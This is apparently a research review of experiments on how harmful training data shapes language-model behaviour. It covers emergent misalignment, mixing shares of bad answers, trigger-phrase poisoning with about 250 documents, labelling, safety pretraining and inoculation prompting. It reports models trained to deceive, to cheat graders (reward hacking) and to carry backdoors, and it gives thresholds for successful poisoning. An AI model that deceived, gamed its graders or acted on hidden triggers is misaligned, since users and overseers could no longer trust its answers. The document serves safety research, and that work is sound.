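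Models also seem to absorb documents more deeply in training than in a prompt. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F, either in a system prompt or through fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents. Both methods affected how the model answered related questions. When a second model argued against the false claim for four turns, the prompted model often abandoned it, while the fine-tuned model usually defended it unless the claim was absurd. A model can compare a document in its prompt with what it learned earlier, but training on the document changes what it has learned. This is only indirect evidence that harmful documents would do more damage in training, because the study tested false facts rather than bad character.

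The subject of the document matters too. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's replies. The financial and sports snippets in Gemini's prompt were not about AI assistants. Documents that describe how an assistant behaves might have more influence, as they did in the training experiments by Tice and colleagues.

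Fine-tuning on harmless descriptions in the assistant's replies can also affect a model's advice. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from high cliffs. Qwen3-4B's misalignment rate on questions about people's physical safety rose from 6.9% to 18.3%. The harm stayed narrow, and none of the four models exceeded 2% on the standard questions for emergent misalignment. Bakman and colleagues suggest that the model represents the training questions and the safety questions similarly, so training on the first also changes its answers to the second. Presenting something as a description may therefore give less protection in training than in a prompt.

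It is also unclear whether behaviour learned from a prompt spreads more or less widely than behaviour learned in training. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) found that models often generalised more flexibly from information in a prompt than from the same information in fine-tuning. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggest the reverse for misalignment, but the training and prompt experiments used different advice and very different numbers of examples.

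Li, Dai and colleagues contrasted fine-tuned models with models given eight evil answers in their prompts, but this contrast is weaker evidence against the analogy than it seems. They measured each test prompt's distance from the insecure code used for fine-tuning, which the prompted models were never given. The eight evil answers also responded to broad questions rather than programming tasks. A fair comparison would use the same narrow examples for fine-tuning and prompting.

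The prompt experiment isolates the effect of presentation better than any of the training studies, and it shows that presentation alone can determine whether harmful text affects a susceptible model's answers. It can't explain why toxic text in pretraining might help, because the team did not test whether the documents made Gemini better at recognising harm or easier to correct.

A method from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) could extend the same comparison to pretraining. A language model writes short first-person reflections on ordinary documents, guided by a written set of values. Developers insert each reflection into its document after a special marker, which later introduces the assistant's replies in chats. The model being pretrained learns to predict both the document and the reflection. Researchers could put the same harmful passage before the marker for one model and after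 it for another, then give both identical post-training. Both models would learn to predict the passage, so any difference between them would come from whether it was part of the document or the assistant's reflection.

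## Changing the share of harmful examples

Fine-tuning did more harm than pretraining, which is consistent with the share of bad text in each, since it made up all of the fine-tuning data but only a tenth of the pretraining data. The total amount of bad text can't explain the difference. In Li and colleagues' 10% model, the 4chan posts came to about 2.2 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as much text as 6,000 harmful replies. Researchers have tested the effect of the share by mixing good answers into harmful fine-tuning sets.

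### Mixing good and bad answers

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers each time and varied how many were bad. One series mixed secure and insecure code, and the other mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong. For code, it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure, and it was still mild. The best share of 4chan data in pretraining, 10%, is below both thresholds, so a model fine-tuned on the same proportion of bad data would probably have passed the standard test.

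The earlier calculation of odds shows why there might be a threshold and why it could differ between fields. Suppose a wrong health answer doubles the odds that the assistant is a villain, and a correct one multiplies them by 0.8. The odds then rise overall only if

*s × log 2 > (1 − s) × log 1.25*

which is true once *s* exceeds about 24%. If insecure code is weaker evidence of bad character and raises the odds by only 10%, the threshold becomes about 70%. These numbers are only illustrative, but in any calculation of this kind the threshold depends on the share of bad answers and not on how many there are.

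The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, while the model's misalignment rate was still zero. Wang and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a safe limit, because other researchers have changed models' behaviour with much smaller fractions of bad data.

The data set always contained 6,000 answers, so a larger share of bad answers also meant a larger number of them. To separate the effects of share and number, researchers need to change the number while keeping the share fixed.

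### A few hundred bad answers are enough

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested samples of different sizes from a data set that contained only bad answers. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant on 5,900 of Wang and colleagues' wrong answers about careers produced a misalignment rate of about 45%. Using a random 5% of those answers, or about 300, produced a slightly higher rate. The effect mostly disappeared only at 1%, or about 60 answers.

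Training on 300 bad answers alone made Olmo 3 broadly misaligned, while training on 1,500 wrong health answers mixed with 4,500 correct ones had only a mild effect on GPT-4o. This comparison is rough because the models and judges differ, but it suggests that once there are a few hundred bad answers, their share of the data matters much more than their number.

But some bad answers do more harm than others. Paulo and colleagues estimated each answer's influence by comparing the change that training on it would make to the model's weights with the change that would make misaligned replies to the test questions more likely. They then removed a fifth of the answers and retrained the model, 12 times for each way of choosing which answers to remove. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to about 40%, and removing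 the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

Training on only a tenth of the answers produced larger differences. The rate was about 20 percentage points higher with the most influential tenth than with a random tenth, and about 20 points lower with the least influential tenth. This is partly because a model learns the narrow task less thoroughly from less influential answers. After training on the least influential fifth, the model gave bad career advice less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on the full set.

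The share of bad data is therefore only a rough measure of its danger, even within one field. Removing the answers that a safety classifier rated most harmful hardly changed the misalignment rate, so the classifier was of limited help in finding the most influential ones. Developers also can't simply reuse a ranking made with another model, because the most influential answers differed between model families.

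### Thresholds that depend on the test

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, looked for the share of wrong answers at which a model becomes misaligned in coding, finance, health and law. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the answers were correct, and repeated each run with three random seeds. Misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, except in coding, where the share of wrong answers made no difference.

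Ouyang and colleagues' threshold for health advice is far higher than the 25% that Wang and colleagues found with the same model and number of examples. The sampling method may explain the difference. Ouyang and colleagues tested at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer, so a model that normally misbehaves in one answer out of 20 could appear aligned.

The paper also contradicts itself about the effect of 10–25% incorrect data. According to the abstract, these shares damage performance in the field but not moral alignment, whereas the discussion section reports a tenfold rise in misaligned and dangerous answers. The graphs use GPT-4o *without* fine-tuning as the point for 100% correct data, so they can't separate the effect of a few wrong answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Readers can reasonably trust the general trend but not the exact thresholds.

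Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, found harm at much smaller shares by measuring dishonesty. Their test first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. For example, a model acting as a sales assistant might tell customers a product is safe when it knows the product is under investigation. When wrong medical answers made up 1% of an otherwise ordinary instruction data set, the honesty score fell by 25% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and by 8% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the original models.

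Hu and colleagues' second test, of deception, gave noisier results. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% with no bad data, 30.6% with 30% bad data and 26.7% with 50%. They say that Llama needs about 30% bad data to become clearly more deceptive, but the lower rate at 50% makes this doubtful. One of the test's five categories seems to have only about 16 questions, so one answer can change its score by six points.

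No share of bad data is clearly safe on every test. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues found in *Selective Generalization* that adding examples of good behaviour to the training data was not enough to prevent misalignment. Penalising the model for changing its original answers to such examples worked better, though it somewhat reduced what the model learned.

### Safe on standard questions, unsafe near the topic

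Good data can also make misalignment harder to find without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every seafood recipe included something poisonous, and the other recipes were safe. The seafood recipes made up 10, 20 or 30% of the data.

None of these models gave a misaligned answer to the standard questions. The researchers then gave the questions a maritime setting. The version of GPT-4o trained on 20% harmful recipes gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% when told the user was bored on a fishing trip. These rates rose with the share of harmful recipes.

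The researchers found a larger effect when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4%, whereas Wang and colleagues found some misalignment with 75% insecure code. This may be because Wang and colleagues added secure code, which looks much less like the test questions than helpful conversations do. That explanation fits the finding by Li, Dai and colleagues that misbehaviour decreases as prompts become less similar to the harmful training prompts.

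When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as code, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 22.3% when 20% of the training examples were insecure code and 25.0% when 90% were. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 31.2% and 43.3%. On the question about what the model would wish for, GPT-4o's rate fell at some higher shares. The researchers trained six models at three of the shares, and the differences were too large to be due to chance.

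The order of the data mattered far more than the share of insecure code. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code reduced the rate under the same system prompt to 0.41%. Insecure code made up more than a third of all the examples, yet the rate was about fifty times lower than when it made up a fifth of the mixture. The two experiments weren't designed as a matched pair, so some of this gap could have other causes, but a difference this large is hard to explain by share.

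### When clean data strengthens the effect

Adding clean data can make a model worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant cheating on small tasks by exploiting how they are graded. Each example had the same unusual system prompt. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned after training, up from 4.3% before.

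They then replaced about four fifths of the harmful examples with the same number of good answers to similar tasks, given under an ordinary system prompt. The misalignment rate under the unusual prompt more than doubled, to 15.7%, even though the model saw only about a fifth as many harmful examples. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate was 4.5%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples help the model learn which feature of the data predicts the bad behaviour. In the harmful data, the unusual prompt and the type of task always appear together, so either could predict cheating. If the model links cheating to the task, little bad behaviour will appear in an unrelated conversation. Clean examples of the same task rule out that link and leave the prompt as the best predictor.

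They express this as a simple regression model, in which the strength of the trait when the cue appears is

*L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm))*

Here *n* is the number of harmful examples, *m* is the number of clean ones, and *q* is how closely the clean tasks resemble the harmful ones, from 0 to 1. *a* is how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and *c* is how strongly it resists linking the trait to the cue. *c* is assumed to be much larger than *a*, so with no clean data the last term is large and *L* stays close to zero, however many harmful examples there are. Similar clean data makes that term smaller, but unrelated clean data (*q* = 0) has no effect.

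The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. When the clean examples were general instructions instead of similar tasks, the rate was 9.7%, and when they were mathematics problems it was 6.0%, about the same as with harmful data alone. The effect also appeared with harmless traits. In one experiment, modern bird names were added to a set of archaic ones, with a different user name for each kind. When Qwen3-8B was then given the user name from the archaic examples, it wrote like a Victorian 71.9% of the time, up from 8.1% without the modern names.

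The misalignment result is less certain than the one for bird names. Clarke and colleagues did only three runs per mixture and report each run at its worst point in training. They also tested only small models and did no pretraining experiments.

If the 4chan model learned to link toxicity to one forum's style, contrast with clean web text could also be the reason. But ordinary web pages are not a close match for forum posts, so they would provide only a weak contrast. Any such link was also incomplete, because the untreated 4chan model wrote more toxic text after ordinary web prompts too.

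### Number or fraction in pretraining

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question, which found that the number of bad documents matters and their fraction hardly does. The team pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more clean text, and inserted documents designed to make a model write gibberish after a particular phrase.

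About 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens, were enough at every model size, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only when a certain phrase appeared. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the result.

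This result seems to contradict the mixing experiments because the two concern different behaviours. The gibberish response depends on a phrase that ordinary text almost never contains, so training on ordinary text does little to remove it. A general habit such as rudeness is easier to unlearn because every polite page trains the model against it. The number of bad examples should therefore matter most for behaviour tied to a rare cue, and their share should matter most for general behaviour.

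Evidence on general language quality supports the second half of this. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models pretrained with and without corrupted text, keeping the total number of tokens the same. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token) and found that it approximately followed a power law:

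*damage ≈ C × (corrupted share)ᵃ*

In a simple smooth model of training, the exponent *a* would be 2. A small share of bad text would shift the weights in proportion to that share, and because the loss is flat at its minimum, the damage would grow with the square of the shift. Cutting the share tenfold would then cut the damage a hundredfold. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Under a power law, even a very small share of bad text does some general damage.

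Toxicity in the untreated 4chan models also kept rising as the share of 4chan posts increased, and even a small share caused some harm.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their models' hidden behaviour would survive realistic post-training. But further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a similar behaviour, in which a phrase made the model switch languages, so later training matters even for behaviour tied to a cue.

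### How much the share can explain

Even when the training stage and the form of the harmful examples stay the same, their share can determine whether an assistant passes the standard test for misalignment. This helps explain why the headline fine-tuning results are so dramatic. Most realistic fine-tuning sets would contain some good answers, and even a modest number can hide much of the effect.

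But results also differ greatly when the share stays the same. When bad examples made up about 1% of midtraining, Tice and colleagues' finished assistant behaved much better if it had also seen such examples in pretraining. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 only on villain-themed text, machine-written answers seemed to do more harm than web pages, though this difference is less certain.

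A more realistic test would mix harmful replies into a full post-training set. Olmo 3 Instruct was fine-tuned on 2.15 million prompts, so 6,000 harmful replies would be less than 0.3% of the data. Researchers could increase that share to 10%, the share that worked best in the 4chan experiment, and test each model on standard questions and on questions close to the harmful topic.

Even if the diluted replies did no harm, a small share of bad text might explain why a model is unharmed, but not why it ends up better than a model trained on clean text. The share of 4chan posts affected the size of the benefit, but the benefit itself must come from something the model learns from toxic text that later training can use.

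## Labelling harmful text as harmful

Harmful question-and-answer pairs had little effect on Gemini when its prompt labelled them as bad examples. Labels might also work in training, where they could mark what kind of text a model is learning to predict. Researchers have tried this in pretraining, by labelling documents, and in fine-tuning, by adding a request that explains the bad reply.

### Toxicity labels in pretraining

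Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA made an early attempt at this in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They cut a large corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective. About 4% scored 0.5 or higher. They then pretrained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, adding labels to the start of some samples.

One method, MEDA, added "toxicity: 0.5" to toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.1" to the cleanest ones. The other, INST, added a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" or "This is a non-toxic post". INST left about 65% of samples unlabelled, including a tenth of the toxic ones. Li and colleagues used both methods as baselines in the 4chan experiment.

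At test time, the team put the non-toxic label before each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts. With INST, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts was 61% lower than for a model trained without labels. Replacing the toxic samples with clean ones lowered it by only 17%. For an 8.3-billion-parameter model, the reductions were about 70% and 20%.

Nearly all of the benefit depended on having the label in the prompt. Without it, INST reduced toxicity by only roughly 7%, which is about 54 percentage points less than with the label and also less than filtering achieved. The labels made the model's toxicity controllable through the prompt but hardly changed its default behaviour. Prabhumoye and colleagues point out that anyone can make the model more toxic by putting the toxic label in the prompt.

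Labels did not clearly improve recognition of offensive text either. Scores on four detection tasks rose by 1.3% with INST and by 2.5% with filtering. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering harms recognition, but here the team replaced the few samples it removed. When it removed whole toxic documents without replacing them, detection scores fell by 8%.

### Rewriting and tagging unsafe text

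In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues changed the unsafe text as well as labelling it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes the methods. A language model rewrites harmful passages to keep the useful facts and explain why acting on them would be dangerous. It turns the most harmful passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. The developers also insert a special tag into harmful passages, with a 5% chance at each token.

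The tag allows a cautious way of generating text called SafeBeam. The model develops ten candidate continuations at once, and SafeBeam repeatedly discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag. Ordinary sampling picks each token from among the ten most likely, without this check.

Maini and colleagues used the altered text from the start of pretraining. Sam and colleagues tested whether a later start would be better. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, adding the altered text to the safe data either from the start (0%) or after 20% or 60% of training. A fourth model, labelled "100%", never received the altered text and so resembles a model trained on filtered data. They ran the comparison twice, once with rewriting and refusals alone and once with the tags as well.

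The table shows which starting points made the models least likely to produce harmful answers.

| When tested | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction and safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on school mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Under GCG, the automated jailbreak attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

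The best starting point depends on the sampling method because only SafeBeam uses the tag. SafeBeam works well if the model can predict accurately where the tag belongs, and a model that has seen tags from the beginning has had the most training in this. Probes support this explanation. They were better at separating safe from unsafe passages in the model's activations when the altered text was introduced earlier, especially if the text included tags.

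Under ordinary sampling, a clear internal distinction between safe and unsafe text helps only if it affects what the model writes. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that safety text is more effective once the model has a general grasp of language, and that very early safety text may teach only shallow rules. This doesn't explain why a later start gave SafeBeam better protection against GCG.

An earlier start also means more altered text, so the experiment varies both timing and amount. The amount can't fully explain the results, since the model with the most altered text was not the safest under ordinary sampling. The error bars for ordinary sampling seem to cover only repeated sampling from the same models, so random variation in pretraining could account for some of the differences between the 0, 20 and 60% starts.

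Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe data was the least safe. This resembles the 4chan result, but the other models had seen refusals as well as information about harm. Training a model on safe data plus the refusals would show how much the refusals alone contributed.

Every model given altered text kept receiving it until the end of pretraining. This late text about harm made the models safer, presumably because it explained the danger or showed a refusal, whereas late documents about misbehaving AIs lastingly increased misalignment in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. The altered text did no obvious damage to general ability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% for the model that started receiving it earliest and 36.1% for the model trained only on safe data.

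### A verdict after each passage

A tag placed at random can appear before the harmful sentence it refers to. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) put each verdict directly after the text it applies to. They split pretraining documents into passages of about 100 words and used a small classifier to mark each one "Safe" or "Unsafe". Unsafe verdicts also came with the type of harm and an end-of-text marker, so that the model would learn to stop writing. The team added verdicts to the fine-tuning replies in the same way.

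To see what labels add to filtering, the researchers built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. A model could safely learn that a drug causes heart failure, since a patient might need to know, but answering the reverse question of which drug would cause heart failure counted as harmful. The researchers pretrained small models on different versions of the data and taught them all to refuse harmful questions. They then attacked the models in two ways, by writing the first words of the answer for them and by fine-tuning them on harmless data.

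| Pretraining data | Attack by starting the answer (% successful) | Attack by harmless fine-tuning (% successful) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Harmful statements rewritten with a warning | 43.0 | 62.0 |
| Harmful statements removed, verdicts added | 7.6 | 2.2 |

Removing the harmful statements was not enough, because a model could work out the reverse answers from the safe ones. Rewriting them with a warning was worse, because the dangerous fact stayed in the text. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and propensities, since a label may make a model less likely to be abusive but doesn't remove a fact it has learned.

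The team also pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of real web text. They included verdicts in both pretraining and fine-tuning for one model, and only in fine-tuning for another. The first detected 91% of unsafe responses and the second 80%, though the first also raised slightly more false alarms. When the researchers fine-tuned both on harmful replies, the second model stopped giving verdicts much sooner.

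These results depend on the developer controlling any later fine-tuning. In the tests, the team mixed about 30 examples from the model's original fine-tuning data into the attacker's data and made the model begin each reply with a verdict. Without those two precautions, the attack success rate rose from 0 to about 21% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Labels in pretraining therefore gave little protection to a model whose weights an attacker could freely retrain.

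### Insecure code for a class

The clearest test of framing in fine-tuning is a control from the original emergent misalignment experiment. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code the same but changed the users' requests, so that users asked for code with security holes and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on secure programming. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned.

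The two versions had the same replies, in the same slot and at the same stage of training, and both consisted entirely of bad code. Models trained on the teaching version did not become broadly misaligned, but *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that they still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original.

The protection was incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* describes a later test that added a note to each standard question that the user was preparing class materials and had legitimate purposes. With the note, GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never without it. Models trained on secure code stayed close to zero either way. For GPT-4o, the rate with the note was only 0.3%.

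### Inoculation prompting

Two teams independently turned this kind of framing into a general method called inoculation prompting. Before fine-tuning, developers add an instruction to the training prompts to request the unwanted behaviour. They leave the replies unchanged, and they drop the instruction when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues give a harmless example. They translated correct answers to school mathematics problems into Spanish and put them in capital letters. Suppose a developer wants a model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish. Training on the unchanged answers teaches both, so the developer adds the system prompt "You always respond in Spanish" to every training example and removes it after training. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then answered general questions under a neutral prompt to be helpful and concise.

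| Training instruction | English in capitals (%) | Spanish without capitals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trait mentioned | 2 | 0 |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75 | 0 |
| Always use capitals | 0 | 96 |

The model trained with the Spanish instruction mostly answered in English, in capital letters, even though none of the training answers were in English. But the method is sensitive to wording. The figure fell from 75% to 35% when the neutral prompt asked only for a helpful assistant.

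To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This sharply reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music, while the models kept their narrow habits. The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which used the method in reinforcement learning on models that learned to cheat and, according to *Conditional misalignment*, reported a 75–90% reduction in emergent misalignment.

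The test closest to the 4chan experiment used real abuse. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned the base model Qwen2-7B on 24,000 Reddit replies from a forum where people try to change each other's minds. They chose replies that were both persuasive and toxic, and used them as the assistant's responses. During training, the prompt asked for a mean or harassing response.

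Four of the five instructions the team tried made the model less toxic in normal use than the usual alternative of training without an instruction and asking for politeness afterwards. Strongly worded instructions worked best. The instruction to write a reply that would "trigger a moderation API" failed, perhaps because it describes abuse only indirectly. The less toxic models were also slightly more persuasive, so they had still learned from the replies. Inoculation didn't significantly change how often the model complied with harmful requests. The team didn't ask the model the standard questions for emergent misalignment, so the experiment doesn't show whether abusive replies cause broad misalignment.

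### Why asking for bad behaviour may prevent it

On the persona account, when a user asks for insecure code for a security class, the request explains the reply, because both a conscientious assistant and a malicious one might write such code. In the earlier calculation of odds, the reply is about equally likely from either character, so the odds stay the same however many examples the model sees. An instruction to be evil works a little differently, because it explains the evil replies within that conversation without requiring the assistant's character to change elsewhere.

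Wichers and colleagues offer a simpler account that doesn't mention character. Training closes the gap between what the model does under the training prompt and what the training replies show. If the prompt already produces most of the behaviour, there is little left to learn:

*change in normal use = k × (level in the training replies − level the prompt already produces)*

*k* measures how much of a change learned under the training prompt carries over to normal use. Suppose the training replies score 80 out of 100 for hostility and the model normally scores 5. Ordinary training has to close a gap of 75 points. If an instruction to be hostile raises the model's score to 70 before training, the gap is only 10. With *k* = 1, hostility in normal use rises by 10 points instead of 75.

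This predicts that the instructions that best bring out a behaviour also protect best against learning it. In four of five tests, the correlation between how well an instruction brought out the behaviour and how well it protected against it was between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth test failed because the base model didn't follow the instructions at all. In another experiment, with GPT-4.1 mini, *k* was usually close to 1. But in one sycophancy test, changing "Behave as if" the user's solution is correct to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective, which the equation doesn't explain.

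The equation also predicts that if an instruction brings out a good trait along with the bad one, the model will learn less of both. When the researchers inoculated a model against playfulness, it failed to learn the empathy they wanted to keep.

Tan and colleagues showed that the instruction's effect depends on what the model already expects. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Alice speaks German. The prompt "You are Alice" then stopped it from learning to answer everyone in German. The same prompt had no such effect on a model that had never learned about Alice. In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt about writing code that didn't mention flaws also failed to help.

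These results fit both accounts, because a prompt that explains a reply also makes the reply less surprising. The experiment on unpopular tastes fits the persona account somewhat better. An instruction about malice reduced misalignment there even though the answers weren't malicious, which suggests that the model had associated those tastes with a malicious character.

### When the prompt comes back

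Both accounts imply that the behaviour should remain available under the training prompt. *Conditional misalignment* confirms this in GPT-4.1, using a small set of training answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. These answers were all in an unusual format. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when asked to use that format.

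The researchers repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This inoculation made the model less likely to call itself Hitler by default, but far more likely to do so when given the instruction. In seven of ten runs, the model called itself Hitler in at most 1% of answers when tested without the instruction. When the researchers restored it, the nine models in which inoculation had worked did so almost every time.

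Other cues brought the behaviour back in some of the models, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters". GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described them as "a maximally truth-seeking AI", although the same prompt didn't have this effect on the original model. Neither account predicts this result. The models seem to have linked the behaviour partly to the form of the instruction, so a developer can't prevent its return by blocking one sentence.

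The problem is smaller when a model learns from its own replies. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for wrong answers. When they gave the models this instruction again, the misalignment rate was 11.6% for models trained on GPT-4.1's own answers and 21.6% for those trained on another model's. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, which may partly explain Anthropic's better results.

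The toxicity doesn't always return on request. After the Reddit training, the inoculated model was less toxic than the ordinary one even when told to be mean. Across all their experiments, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave on request. Their preliminary results suggest that inoculation protects less well in longer training runs, perhaps because the model gradually stops responding to the instruction as a request.

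### Labels, stage and voice

The teaching control shows that the voice explanation needs to be more precise. The insecure code was the assistant's own answer in both versions, so the assistant voice alone can't have caused the broad misalignment. The difference came from what the answer implied about the assistant, given the request. A bad answer to an innocent question implies that the assistant is a bad adviser, but it implies very little about the assistant if the user asked for it.

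Labels work at both stages, but they serve different purposes. A finished assistant already behaves well by default, so an inoculation prompt only has to keep the new behaviour from becoming part of that default. A model in pretraining has no settled default and learns one largely from unlabelled text, which may be why INST had so little effect when the label was missing from the prompt.

The 4chan model may have learned to associate abuse with the forum's style, which would have acted as a label. A harmful answer to a normal question has no such label, so the model has little to associate it with except the assistant. Researchers could test this by rewriting 4chan posts as ordinary web prose, keeping the hostility, and adding them to pretraining in the same proportion. If the forum's style acted as a label, the rewritten posts should make the untreated model more hostile in ordinary contexts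 than the originals did.
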